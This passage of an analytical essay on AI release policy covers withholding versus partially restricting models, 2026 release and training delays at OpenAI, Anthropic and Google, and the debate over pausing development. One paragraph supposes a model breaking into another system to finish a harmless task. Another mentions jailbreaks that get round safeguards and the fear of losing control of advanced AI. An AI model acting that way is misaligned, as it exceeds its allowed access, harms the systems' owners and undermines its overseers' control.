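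The lag also depends partly on other developers' choices. If the developers of open-weight models filtered their training data or kept their most capable models private, restrictions elsewhere would remain effective for longer. If someone stole a leading model's parameters and published them, those restrictions might quickly stop working. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. The parameters of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an external drive.

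A delay of four to seven months is useful only if defenders repair flaws in that time. At the early pace of Project Glasswing, open-source maintainers would still have most of their backlog left at the end of it. Paying people to review and install repairs might therefore do more good than making the restriction slightly stricter.

### When to withhold the whole model

Withholding the whole model makes sense for a narrow tool that people use mostly to do harm. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of DeepNude, an application that made fake nude pictures from photographs of clothed people. In such cases, they see it as an advantage that a restriction can destroy the system's whole value. A general model has too many good uses for this argument alone to justify withholding it, so the developer also needs a reason to think that a partial restriction would fail.

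OpenAI stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The concern was what the model might do by itself. Partial restriction works less well in such a case because this behaviour is much harder to separate from the model's ordinary work than a forbidden topic is. A filter that blocks requests for exploits may not help if an honest user asks for a harmless job and the model breaks into another system to finish it. Vetting the user doesn't help much either. The developer could take away the model's tools and network access, but the model could then no longer do many of the tasks that make it useful.

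Anthropic paused the general release of its newest models until it could improve its filters for detecting misuse. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the filters "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic thought that a partial restriction could work but did not yet have a good enough one. It also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

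Reports of Anthropic's 30 November announcement differ on what the company delayed by six weeks. Johnson linked the six weeks to the release of a finished model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the pause in releases had no fixed end and that the six weeks applied to the initial training of the next model, which Anthropic moved from November to January. WPXI also reports that the delay concerned training.

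Delaying training can help in ways that delaying release can't. Barnett argues that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, nobody can prove that its developer has deleted every copy, because training produces many. A developer that keeps a finished model private still has to protect it from theft and from misuse by its own staff. Anthropic used the six weeks partly to set up computing systems that better protect model parameters, and it moved technical staff to safety and security work.

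A delay can sacrifice little benefit compared with the harm it might prevent. In the invented example, withholding the whole model for six weeks loses about $1.2 billion of benefit. That is worthwhile if better safeguards then lower the total chance of the $100 billion misuse by more than 1.2 percentage points. If nobody improves the safeguards during the delay, it would mostly postpone the risk.

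Google's delay with Gemini 4 Argon was much shorter, at 13 days. On 30 September 2026, the company gave the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts and said it would collect their feedback before a wider release, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google reported that early testers used the model to find a flaw that exposed sensitive personal information in software used by hospitals around the world. On 13 October, the company opened the model to businesses, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

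The AI Security Institute's staff found weaknesses in Fable 5's filters within days, so two weeks may be enough to find them in a model's filters. But defenders need far longer to repair most of the flaws a new model can find, so much of that work was probably unfinished when the second group of users got Argon. Google also had a commercial reason to hurry, since it was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*.

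Some critics think much longer pauses are necessary. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He mainly worries that developers will lose control of AI systems far more capable than people. He thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make that risk very small, but America's lead over China is much shorter. He therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

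In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the benefits are large. He favours slowing down enough to proceed safely, and thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. The two disagree about how long it will take to learn to make such systems safe. If it takes a few months, a company could do much of the work before its rivals catch up. If it takes many years, no company can gain enough time by withholding its own models, and only an agreement between governments could provide it.

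### Changing the restriction as the evidence changes

A developer can change its choice over the life of a model. It could withhold the model at first, offer most of its capabilities when the safeguards are ready, and publish the parameters once they add little to what people can already download. The table lists the evidence that would justify each change.

| Change | Evidence that would justify it |
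|---|---|
| From withholding to partial restriction | Outside testers find that the safeguards stop a much larger share of misuse than of good use, and that the model stays within its instructions |
| From partial restriction to open release | Equivalent open-weight models are already public, and the model remains no more dangerous than they are after a serious effort to retrain and equip it |
| From partial restriction back to withholding | Someone finds a universal jailbreak, or a dangerous capability that the safeguards don't cover |

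The table has no row for going back from open release, because a developer can't undo it.

Some developers will never want to publish their model's parameters, for commercial as well as safety reasons, but they can still relax a filter when it no longer protects anyone. They are more likely to do this if they write down at the start what the filter is meant to prevent and which open-weight models would make it pointless, because without a stated condition they can always find a reason to wait.
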